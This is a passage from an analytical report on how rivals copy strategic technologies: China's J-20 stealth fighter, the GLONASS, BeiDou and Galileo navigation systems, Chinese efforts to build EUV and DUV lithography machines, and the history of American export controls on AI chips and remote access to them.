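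Production has since grown greatly. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, published in January 2026, estimates that some 300 J-20s were in service by mid-2025 and that the factory was making about 120 a year by late 2025. It calls the newer versions mature and expects about 1,000 in service by 2030. *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026) cites an estimate by Andreas Rupprecht, a specialist on Chinese military aircraft, that around 500 had been delivered by mid-2026. The United States has 185 F-22s, 143 of them assigned to combat units. It also has F-35s and is still buying more.

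These are outside estimates, and production numbers are a poor guide to how well an aircraft would perform. China does not publish the J-20's radar cross-section, and the commander of American air forces in the Pacific said in 2022 that the plane was not worth losing much sleep over. But stealth aircraft are hard to manufacture to the required precision, and a factory that makes 120 a year has presumably learned much of what the Gillis thought China would struggle to learn. In 2014, before they wrote, testimony to a US congressional commission, in USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, had already described manufacturing as no longer an obstacle for Chinese weapon makers, although their applied research was still too weak in most areas.

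China is also building a smaller stealth fighter, the J-35, and has flown at least two prototypes of a more advanced generation. Those programmes can draw on the engineers, suppliers and test data that the J-20 produced. The need to acquire tacit knowledge slowed China's first stealth fighter, but having that knowledge probably made the next ones quicker to develop. The Gillis allowed that China might eventually succeed, but claimed that it could not catch up easily or cheaply. The record supports that claim, but they underestimated how fast China would advance once it had made the initial investment.

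### How long is twelve years?

How much a twelve-year lead matters depends on how quickly the weapon becomes obsolete. Newer battleships outclassed Dreadnought within five years, so Germany's three-year delay covered much of the ship's time among the best in the world. A computer chip is obsolete well before it is twelve years old. The F-22 is still a front-line fighter after 21 years, so a rival aircraft that arrives twelve years late can threaten it for decades.

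American officials had expected the lead to last longer. In July 2009, while defending his decision to stop buying F-22s at 187 aircraft, the defence secretary, Robert Gates, said that China was projected to have no fifth-generation fighters by 2020 and only a handful by 2025. China's J-20 entered service around 2017, and the country had roughly 300 of them by 2025.

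## Satellite navigation: rivals to a service that was open to all

American law bars the sale of the F-22 even to close allies, but anyone in the world can use the civilian signals of the Global Positioning System (GPS) free of charge. The Soviet Union, China and the European Union nevertheless each built their own global system: GLONASS, BeiDou and Galileo. Lack of access therefore cannot be the only reason rivals copy American technology.

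A navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver works out its distance from the satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive. It needs three satellites to fix its position and a fourth to correct for its own cheap, imprecise clock. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a timing error that small puts the measured distance off by 300 metres. Whoever runs the satellites can introduce such errors on purpose.

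### Free, but not guaranteed

Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, under the name Selective Availability. Its own forces had receivers that could remove the error. Everyone else's calculated position could be off by up to 100 metres, and occasionally more, according to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000). A timing error of about a third of a millionth of a second is enough to produce an error of that size. The aim was to deny enemies the system's full accuracy, but Selective Availability could only be applied worldwide, so it affected American civilians too. The US Coast Guard meanwhile ran ground stations that measured the error at known points and broadcast corrections, which gave ships an accuracy of one to three metres.

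In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) promised that civilian GPS would be up to ten times as accurate from midnight on 1 May. In 1996 he had committed the government to stop degrading the signals by 2006, under a policy that also sought to get the rest of the world to use American GPS technology. But in the 2000 statement he also said the United States had shown it could "selectively deny GPS signals on a regional basis" when its security was threatened.

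In regional denial, troops jam the civilian signals around a battlefield by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Receivers there lose the signal, while those elsewhere keep it. American forces can keep using an encrypted military signal if it is far enough in frequency from the civilian ones that the noise doesn't interfere with it.

In 2007 the US government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without Selective Availability, according to the official American account, *Selective Availability*. This ruled out a return to degrading civilian signals worldwide in the long run, but it did not limit jamming. In December 2004, President George W. Bush had signed a policy that reportedly required the Defense Department to plan for shutting off civilian GPS in certain emergencies and for denying adversaries the use of foreign systems (*US to Shut Down GPS in Crisis* (2004)).

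### GLONASS, begun in the Cold War and rebuilt after it

The Soviet Union started GLONASS in 1976 and launched the first satellite in 1982, while GPS was still an unfinished military project. Soviet commanders wanted the same guidance for their ships, aircraft and missiles, and would hardly have relied on an American signal for it. President Reagan offered GPS to civilian airliners only in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. The original GLONASS programme began before that offer, so it is not evidence of whether sharing a technology prevents others from copying it.

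Russia's rebuilding of GLONASS is a better test. Russia completed the system at the end of 1995, a few months after the United States declared GPS fully operational, and then ran out of money to replace satellites that lasted only a few years. By 2001 fewer than ten still worked. GPS was by then the only complete system, it was free, and its civilian accuracy had just improved tenfold. Russia nevertheless paid for new satellites and restored worldwide coverage in 2011.

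Russian consumers had less reason to care who owned the satellites. In 2010 the conglomerate Sistema proposed banning devices that could receive only GPS, and a newspaper article about the proposal claimed that Washington had switched off the civilian signal during its operations in Iraq. A letter to the editor, *Iraq, Not U.S., Halted GPS Signals* (The Moscow Times, 2010), denied this. The US government also denies it in *Frequently Asked Questions About GPS*, saying that it has never deactivated GPS since 1995 and that millions of users would have noticed if it had. That argument is convincing for the worldwide service but does not apply to local jamming, which the United States says it is prepared to do.

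### BeiDou and the missiles of 1996

A popular story traces BeiDou to a GPS failure during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. It comes from an unnamed retired officer quoted in Chan's 2009 South China Morning Post article, *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*. The officer said that China fired three missiles into the sea near Taiwan as a warning, and that the first hit its target, but then "we lost track of the second and the third". In later versions, such as the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation's *PNT, Sovereignty, & BeiDou Genesis*, China blames the United States for altering or denying the GPS signals that guided the missiles, and responds to the humiliation with a 24-year effort to replace GPS.

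BeiDou began too early for this to be its origin. China's State Council says work began in 1994, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *BeiDou And Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation*, and the engineer Chen Fangyun had proposed a Chinese system with two satellites as early as 1983.

The type of missile also casts doubt on the newspaper article's account. The missiles were DF-15s, which both CSIS's *DF-15* and FAS's *DF-15 [CSS-6 / M-9]* describe as using inertial guidance. An inertial system measures the missile's own acceleration and needs no outside signal. In 2000, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) still described GPS as a possible future addition. It also thought the launches near Taiwan had been more accurate than anyone expected of Chinese missiles, and it counted four of them in 1996, not three. The newspaper article also blames the crisis on a statement about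 "state-to-state" relations that Taiwan's president did not make until 1999.

The story may still be partly true. A missile could have carried a GPS receiver so its crew could follow the flight, which would fit the officer's words about losing track. But nobody has produced evidence of this, and losing such a receiver would not have sent the missile off course.

An earlier incident fits the dates better. In 1993 the United States suspected a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stranded in the Indian Ocean for 24 days, and China alleged that the Americans had jammed its GPS. The Jamestown Foundation says work on a Chinese system began immediately afterwards. The allegation remains unproven, but Chinese leaders did not need proof to worry about depending on GPS, which they had also watched American forces use in the Gulf War two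 years earlier. Whatever happened in 1996 probably strengthened the case for a programme they had already approved.

The first BeiDou was a poor substitute for GPS. In *The Military Capabilities and Implications of China's Indigenous Satellite-Based Navigation System*, Forden (2004) calculated its accuracy from the orbits of its three satellites, which China launched between 2000 and 2003. They covered an area from roughly the eastern tip of Arabia to just beyond Australia. A user normally had to send a signal through the satellites to a control centre, which calculated the position and sent it back. Within most of China this was about as accurate as GPS, but the signal could give away a soldier's position, and the system reportedly failed for anything moving faster than about 280 metres a second. A user with an atomic clock could find his position without transmitting. Forden found that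 this method was too inaccurate for most conventional forces, though it could have improved the aim of Chinese nuclear missiles fired at the United States.

China then built satellites that worked the same way as GPS. They served Asia and the Pacific from the end of 2012 and the whole world from July 2020.

### Galileo, built by allies

The European Union decided in 1998 to pursue its own system, Galileo, even though most of its members were American allies. The European Commission explained why in a note that Times Higher Education published as *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002). The Commission expected every European weapon to depend on satellite navigation within 20 years, and thought Europe would lose its autonomy in defence without Galileo. It was equally worried about industry, because one American company was already refusing to sell European manufacturers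 the chip that decoded the military signal and would supply only complete receivers, at 10 to 50 times the price.

Galileo was to include an encrypted signal for governments, the Public Regulated Service, which would keep working in a crisis when other services might not. The Pentagon objected to its frequencies. The United States was about to move its own military signal away from the civilian ones so that it could jam civilian signals without disrupting its own. If Galileo's government signal shared the new military frequencies, American forces could not jam it without also jamming their own signal. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, explained this in letters to European defence ministers dated 1 December 2001, quoted in AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001). Hansard (2002), the record of the British parliament, confirms that Britain received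 one.

The Commission replied that encryption would keep the signal out of enemy hands, and that the Americans seemed mainly to be protecting their "world monopoly on secure navigation services". Six European governments, including Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, opposed releasing €450 million for development on 7 December (Dombey 2001, Financial Times). The French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they gave up Galileo and other space projects (The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*). Ministers released the money in March 2002. They also faced a deadline, because Galileo would lose its claim to its frequencies under international rules unless a satellite was using them by 13 February 2006. The first test satellite was launched seven weeks before the deadline.

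The two sides settled the dispute on 26 June 2004. The treaty, published in the Irish Treaty Series as *Agreement on the Promotion, Provision and Use of Galileo and GPS* (2012), bars the systems from interfering with each other, except locally in areas of military operations. Each side's signals must meet agreed criteria that let the other prevent hostile use in a war zone while preserving the service outside it. Neither side may restrict its open service "except for reasons of national security". The US Department of State's *U.S.-EU Summit* (2004) stated that Galileo would not harm NATO forces' ability to wage navigation warfare.

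Galileo had created a small security dilemma between allies, since a signal meant to make Europe safer would have weakened the American ability to jam satellite navigation as a defence. Separating the frequencies largely removed the dilemma. The United States could still jam, and Europe got a system that Washington could not switch off.

Galileo began its first services in December 2016, and the European GNSS Service Centre now claims more than four billion users in *Galileo G1 E5 Quasi-pilot upgrade is completed*. The encrypted government signal, which mattered most to the argument about autonomy, took much longer. Its start was delayed from 2025 to 2026, according to Wall's *Europe's Galileo Secure Service Start Slips*, and EUSPA, the EU's space agency, was still preparing for it in June 2026.

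### Three copies and no arms race

The costs below are rounded from public budgets and press reports, and they do not all cover the same expenses. They are consistent with an estimate of tens of billions of dollars for the three systems together.

| System | Work began | Global service | Years after GPS | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GLONASS** | 1976 | 1995, restored in 2011 | Less than 1; 16 for the restored system | $5 billion for the rebuilding |
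| **Galileo** | 1998 | 2016 (initial) | 21 | €10 billion by 2020 |
| **BeiDou** | 1994 | 2020 | 25 | $10 billion |

The United States had 28 navigation satellites in 2004 and kept its fleet at about that size while Russia, Europe and China launched their own. It had no reason to add more, because a Chinese satellite does not make an American one less useful. About 24 to 30 satellites are enough to cover the world, and each system stopped growing at roughly that size.

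Extra satellites help everyone. Suppose eight GPS satellites are above the horizon but tall buildings hide five of them. A receiver needs four to fix its position, so the remaining three are too few. If it can also see three Galileo satellites, it has six. But the two systems keep slightly different time, and a receiver that does not know the difference needs a fifth satellite to calculate it. The 2004 treaty therefore requires both sides to broadcast the time difference, and it commits them to a common design for their open civilian signals. Modern phones use several systems at once.

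Espionage mattered little because rivals could learn the principles from published work, and the systems' owners publish specifications for their civilian signals so that companies can make receivers. The difficult parts were accurate clocks in orbit, reliable rockets and decades of funding. Spies might have helped with the clocks, but a country still had to build and launch the satellites.

The military contest has moved to jamming and ways of resisting it. In March 2026 Al Jazeera reported rumours that Iran was using BeiDou to aim at American and Israeli targets, and quoted an analyst's claim that BeiDou's military signal could not be jammed. Todd Humphreys, an American navigation specialist, doubts that claim in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Fact-Checking Misleading Claim that China's BeiDou is "Unjammable"*, but he would not be surprised if Iranian drones and missiles used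 BeiDou. If they do, jamming GPS alone no longer stops them. The American monopoly on a complete system ended without a race, but the United States still lost some military advantage as a result.

### Access that the owner can withdraw

Free GPS discouraged private competitors. The European Commission had planned for a company to run Galileo, and a study predicted a modest profit. Talks with industry collapsed in 2007, partly because few customers would pay for a service that GPS provided free, and the EU paid for the satellites itself.

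Fear of losing access to GPS explains why free use did not stop other countries from building alternatives. American promises could not remove that fear, because the government kept saying that it might deny the signal in a war. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that the possibility of denial was enough to drive both allies and rivals to build their own systems. That is too simple for GLONASS, which the Soviet Union began as a military counterpart to GPS, and for Galileo, which was also meant to help European industry.

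The two authors see the same problem in AI. In June 2026 an American export control order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. Before wider access to one of them returned on 1 July, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

Any policy of keeping rivals dependent, including selling AI chips to China for that purpose, gives them a reason to find a substitute, because the supplier can cut them off. Finding one may take a long time. BeiDou took 26 years to reach global service, and China used GPS in the meantime. Other countries decide that the risk of being cut off does not justify the expense of a substitute. Britain lost its right to Galileo's encrypted signal when it left the EU. It studied building its own system but dropped the idea in 2020, when it still had access to the American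 military signal.

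## The machines that make advanced chips

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, and every producer of the most advanced chips depends on it. China could use GPS while it built BeiDou, but nobody has ever sold it an EUV machine. China has responded with a secret state programme that people involved compare to the Manhattan Project. The programme's prototype generates EUV light, but nobody has reported a working chip from it.

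### Printing circuits with light

Lithography uses light to transfer the pattern of a circuit from a plate called a mask to a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer, and the factory repeats the process dozens of times to build up a chip.

The fineness of the lines depends on the wavelength of the light and on the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. In a single exposure, half the distance from one line to the next cannot be less than a quarter of the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The best of them, immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to raise the numerical aperture to 1.35. Their limit is therefore 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about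 36 nanometres.

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with a numerical aperture of 0.33 the limit falls to about 10 nanometres. Standard EUV machines reach 13 nanometres in practice, according to *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026). The names chipmakers give to generations of chips, such as "7-nanometre", are no longer measurements.

EUV light is hard to make and steer. ASML's machine fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning them into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors instead of passing through lenses. The mirrors also absorb a lot of it. If ten mirrors and a reflective mask each reflect 70 per cent of the light, only about 2 per cent (0.7^11) reaches the wafer. With a weak light source, each exposure therefore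 takes so long that the factory cannot process enough wafers to pay for a machine that costs more than $200 million.

### How ASML came to be the only maker

Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented the first results of extreme ultraviolet lithography in 1986 to an audience that hardly believed him. American national laboratories took up the work, and when the government cut their funding in the 1990s, the chipmaker Intel organised a consortium that committed $250 million to keep them going. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey 2024) follows the technology from Kinoshita's presentation to the first products in 2019.

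Canon and Nikon of Japan then led the world in lithography sales. The US government would not let the consortium license its results to them, because it feared that Japan would dominate the industry. ASML was allowed to join in 1999 after promising, among other things, to buy 55 per cent of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers. Two years later it bought the last American maker of lithography machines. ASML's monopoly today is partly the result of this American attempt to keep the technology from Japan, which was an ally as well as a competitor.

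Many specialists expected EUV to fail. In 2005 a conference speaker predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." Canon gave up by 2009 and Nikon in 2011. ASML was short of cash by then, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC together committed $6 billion to keep the work going. ASML then bought Cymer, an American company that made light sources, and solved the remaining problems with help from the German laser maker Trumpf.

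About 5,000 suppliers provide the 100,000 parts of an EUV machine, and ASML reportedly makes only 15 per cent of it in-house. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. ASML owns almost a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that supplies them, and its contracts forbid its main suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else. A new competitor would have to develop its own machine and replace much of this supplier network.

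### Seven nanometres without EUV

A chipmaker without EUV can still use multipatterning to print finer lines than a DUV machine can in one exposure. The chipmaker splits a dense pattern between several masks and exposes the same layer several times, with each exposure filling in the gaps left by the one before. The exposures have to line up almost perfectly, and every extra step increases the risk of spoiling the wafer.

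ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV. If each step ruined one chip in a hundred, 91 per cent of the chips would still work after nine steps, but only 71 per cent after 34. The extra steps also require more masks, chemicals and machine time.

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes its advanced chips this way. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to DUV machines that Chinese companies had stockpiled from ASML, not to any Chinese breakthrough in lithography. SMIC also knew the method worked, because TSMC had used it from 2018. By March 2026 SMIC had advanced to a newer process, N+3. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reports on a Huawei phone processor made with DUV on N+3, and judges it good enough for production.

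TechInsights does not expect the process to suit large AI chips, because too few of them would work. Defects fall roughly at random, so a bigger chip is more likely to contain one. If 70 per cent of phone-sized chips are good, only about 12 per cent of chips six times as large will be (0.7^6). Manufacturers can save some defective chips by switching off the faulty parts, but the losses remain large.

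### Controls on the machines

The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and from 2019 the Dutch withheld the export licence that ASML needed for its first sale there. China could still buy DUV machines. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to add their own controls. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023, and the Dutch did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines that September. The United States extended its rules to some older immersion machines in October 2023, and the Dutch took over licensing for those machines in 2024.

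These rules came in stages, which gave Chinese companies time to buy machines. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. By 2024 China accounted for 41 per cent of ASML's system sales. The rules also banned sales of some machines only to named companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* criticises this approach because other companies could take their place and go on buying American equipment until Washington restricted them too.

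The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would go much further. It would stop sales of immersion machines to SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese companies, as well as the servicing of machines they already own. Allies would have 150 days to adopt comparable rules. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment (Xinhua, *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*, 2026).

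In November, supporters attached the bill to the annual defence bill, which made it much more likely to pass. On 26 November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, relays a Reuters report that, if the bill becomes law, his government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU. Dutch members of parliament then wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the advantage it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)). On 4 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress.

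A ban on servicing would hurt China quickly, because ASML's machines make every advanced chip that China produces and need regular maintenance and spare parts. Chinese factories have already begun using outside engineers and grey-market parts to keep older machines running. But Chinese chipmakers avoid domestic machines mainly because ASML's are better, and a ban would remove that reason. The dispute resembles the quarrels in CoCom, except that one Dutch company would now bear nearly all of the lost sales.

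### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that China had completed an EUV prototype early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Two people with knowledge of the project said that a team of former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. The builders tried to match that size and failed, so they made the prototype many times larger to get more power.

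Some of the prototype's parts came from old ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers, bought second-hand through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. Others reportedly came from Nikon and Canon, despite export restrictions. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and research institutes across the country. The official target is to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

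China was already trying to build its own lithography machines before the restrictions of 2019. The state had backed SMEE, a Shanghai company founded in 2002, to build DUV machines, and an industrial plan of 2015 set EUV as a goal. Reuters dates the present drive to about 2019, when the Dutch withheld the licence and the United States restricted sales to Huawei. Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories in 2020 and soon took a central part in the work. The controls seem to have turned a slow industrial policy into a crash programme, much as Hiroshima turned the work of Kurchatov's laboratory into one.

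The controls also gave Chinese toolmakers customers. SMEE had sold hardly any of its more advanced DUV machines, because a chipmaker that could buy from ASML would lose money by choosing SMEE. Since the end of 2025, new Chinese factories have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. The people on the project told Reuters that the controls had held back China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, argued in reply that the controls had spurred innovation without slowing China down.

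### Progress in 2026

The clearest progress since then has been in DUV. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that had absorbed teams from SMEE and a Huawei-linked start-up, was making immersion machines (The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026)). It planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. ASML expected to ship around 130 in 2026.

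The first Chinese machines are going to chipmakers for testing, and no one has published how fast or accurately they print. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) notes an earlier comparison of a related prototype with a 2008 ASML model. Late deliveries of Japanese parts limited production in 2026. A Financial Times investigation found that the projection lenses in the leading Chinese design came from Zeiss, which says it sells such optics only to ASML (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*).

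China has moved more slowly on EUV. Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing it, and that month the start-up Langdao Silex showed a light source with a claimed 90 per cent Chinese parts. Its output was 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). The sources in ASML's production machines produce about 600 watts, and EUV became commercially viable in 2018 only once reliable sources exceeded 125 watts.

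A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, but with a method that some analysts think will be hard to scale up. Lin Nan, a former ASML scientist who moved to a Chinese state laboratory in 2021, leads another team. Asia Times reports that the team's light source turned 3.42 per cent of the laser's energy into EUV light, against a commercial standard of 5.5 per cent. At that rate, it would need about 1.6 times as much laser energy to produce the same amount of light. No public information connects Lin with the Shenzhen laboratory.

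Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean EUV specialist, suspects that China publicises such prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that the restrictions are pointless (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Researchers who depend on state money also have a reason to publicise their work, since they have to show results. Neither motive applies to the Shenzhen machine, which China had tried to keep secret.

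### What thieves and recruits can carry

Courts have heard several cases over stolen chipmaking secrets, though none of those below concerned a complete lithography machine. ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 over stolen trade secrets. The defendant filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents cited by Reuters, carried on in Beijing with government support. In its 2022 annual report, ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken proprietary data, but it did not think the loss would materially affect its business.

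In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT. That August Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over secrets from TSMC's 2-nanometre process, the most advanced in production. The alleged beneficiary was Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker that hoped to win more of TSMC's orders.

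Samsung's and TSMC's secrets were largely recipes, meaning the order of production steps and the settings for each. A company that already owns similar machines can use a recipe soon after receiving it. CXMT had bought much of its equipment abroad, and CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* estimates that it is now three to four years behind the leading memory makers. The East German industries that gained most from espionage were in a similar position.

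Recruiting experts helps a country copy a lithography machine more than stealing the design does, because a thief still has to make the parts. From 2019 China offered experts abroad signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One ASML veteran's bonus came with an identity card in a false name, and inside the laboratory he met former colleagues who were also using aliases. People on the project said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. Changing employers is usually legal, and ASML finds confidentiality agreements difficult to enforce across borders. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had taken legal action against the recruits.

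The project is also trying to develop its own tacit knowledge. About 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and put them back together while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus when they succeed. This may teach them how a part fits and what it does, but it cannot teach them how Zeiss polishes a mirror. The lack of such optics is the main reason the prototype lags behind ASML's machines.

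China also depends on imported materials. Chinese companies supply less than 1 per cent of the light-sensitive chemicals that the country's more advanced DUV machines use, and they have barely begun research on the chemicals for EUV. If Japan stopped selling these chemicals to China, even an EUV machine made entirely in China would be unusable.

### Around 2030, or well after

Forecasts of a Chinese EUV machine differ by more than a decade, partly because they are about different events.

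| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| **People close to the Shenzhen project (2025)** | No date given | First working chips in 2030; official target 2028 |
| **Dylan Patel, chip analyst (March 2026)** | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Machines short of commercial use by 2030 |
| **AI Futures Project (June 2026)** | Large-scale 7-nanometre production, 2032–2038 | Large-scale 5-nanometre production, 2037–2044 |
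| **UBS, a Swiss bank (September 2026)** | High-volume production in two to five years | Unlikely within ten years |

The AI Futures Project, a research group, based its dates on ASML's history. It judged the Shenzhen prototype comparable to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, so the same interval from 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. Counting instead from the start of each industry's EUV work gives the later dates in the table. ASML's history is a reasonable starting point, but it is only one company's experience.

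News of Chinese DUV production came a month after the forecast but did not refute it, although some reports said it did. The forecast concerned large-scale commercial production of 7-nanometre chips, and five machines on trial are far from that. UBS later estimated a date for DUV several years earlier than the forecast's, although it did not specify 7-nanometre chips. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) says the bank based its view partly on a surge in Chinese patents for light sources and lasers.

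China has some advantages that ASML lacked. It knows that EUV works and which approaches failed, so it can skip liquid xenon, which ASML tried before settling on tin. The Chinese state does not need each supplier to make a profit, and its latest chip investment fund has about $48 billion, with lithography among its targets. AI can already help with the software and may reduce the number of physical experiments. But China's suppliers have much less experience than Zeiss or Trumpf, and SMIC has less to teach a toolmaker than TSMC had.

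The Shenzhen prototype could make its first chip in 2030 and China might still not reach commercial production until the late 2030s. An ASML demonstration machine made the first EUV test chips in 2008, and products containing EUV-made chips went on sale eleven years later. If the Shenzhen prototype makes a chip in 2030 and China takes only half as long as ASML did to go from test chips to products, those products will go on sale in 2035 or 2036. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, which implies a date between 2034 and 2039. So far there is little sign that ASML's monopoly will end sooner than the company expected.

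By the late 2030s ASML will have better machines, and Chinese chips may still lag, as Soviet copies did. But lithography machines stay useful much longer than the chips they print. An immersion model that ASML introduced in 2015 can still make 7-nanometre chips, and Chinese companies have bought it in large numbers. An EUV machine as good as ASML's 2019 model would let China make far better chips than it can now, without asking anyone for a licence. China would need a great many of them, since ASML has already shipped hundreds.

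## AI chips and China's response to American export controls

Without EUV machines, Chinese AI companies can get computing power only by buying the chips that Washington allows, smuggling better ones, renting them abroad, or using Chinese chips. American export controls, which began in 2022, now restrict or forbid the first three. Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. Chinese AI models are nevertheless only months behind the best American ones.

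### One chip from three countries

An AI chip combines a logic die, a piece of silicon that does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies beside it that supplies the data. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, TSMC makes the logic dies in Taiwan, and the Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the memory. No country could make the best AI chips alone, so the monopoly belongs to a group of allies. It covers only those chips, since China makes weaker ones.

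CoCom's members had to agree on their lists, but the United States can now control many foreign chips by itself. Its foreign direct product rule extends American licensing to goods that other countries make with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has widened this rule several times, most notably for chipmaking in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*.

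Even Huawei's own chips have depended on parts from America's allies. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. The United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. In October 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei processor.

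### From the first controls to the H200

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The first controls on AI chips followed in October. They applied to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data, which stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia then sold versions with slower data links, the A800 and H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Those chips had been legal to sell, though some commentators took V3 as proof that the controls had failed.

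In October 2023 the United States banned the sale of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips to China by dropping data transfer speed as a criterion for its export controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power but plenty of fast memory. In December 2024 Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind used in the H20, and of more chipmaking equipment.

In April 2025 President Trump's administration required licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which in practice stopped them, and in July it said it would grant the licences. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

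Trump next allowed sales of the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 but more and faster memory. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), in force from 15 January, officials consider each application separately instead of refusing by default. The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for chips, and that shipments to China will not exceed half of what it has sold in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export.

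### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies could still rent time on chips they could not import. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this loophole and reports that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access.

On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule titled "Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology", which uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The Commerce Department filed the rule the next day, and it took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarizes its terms.

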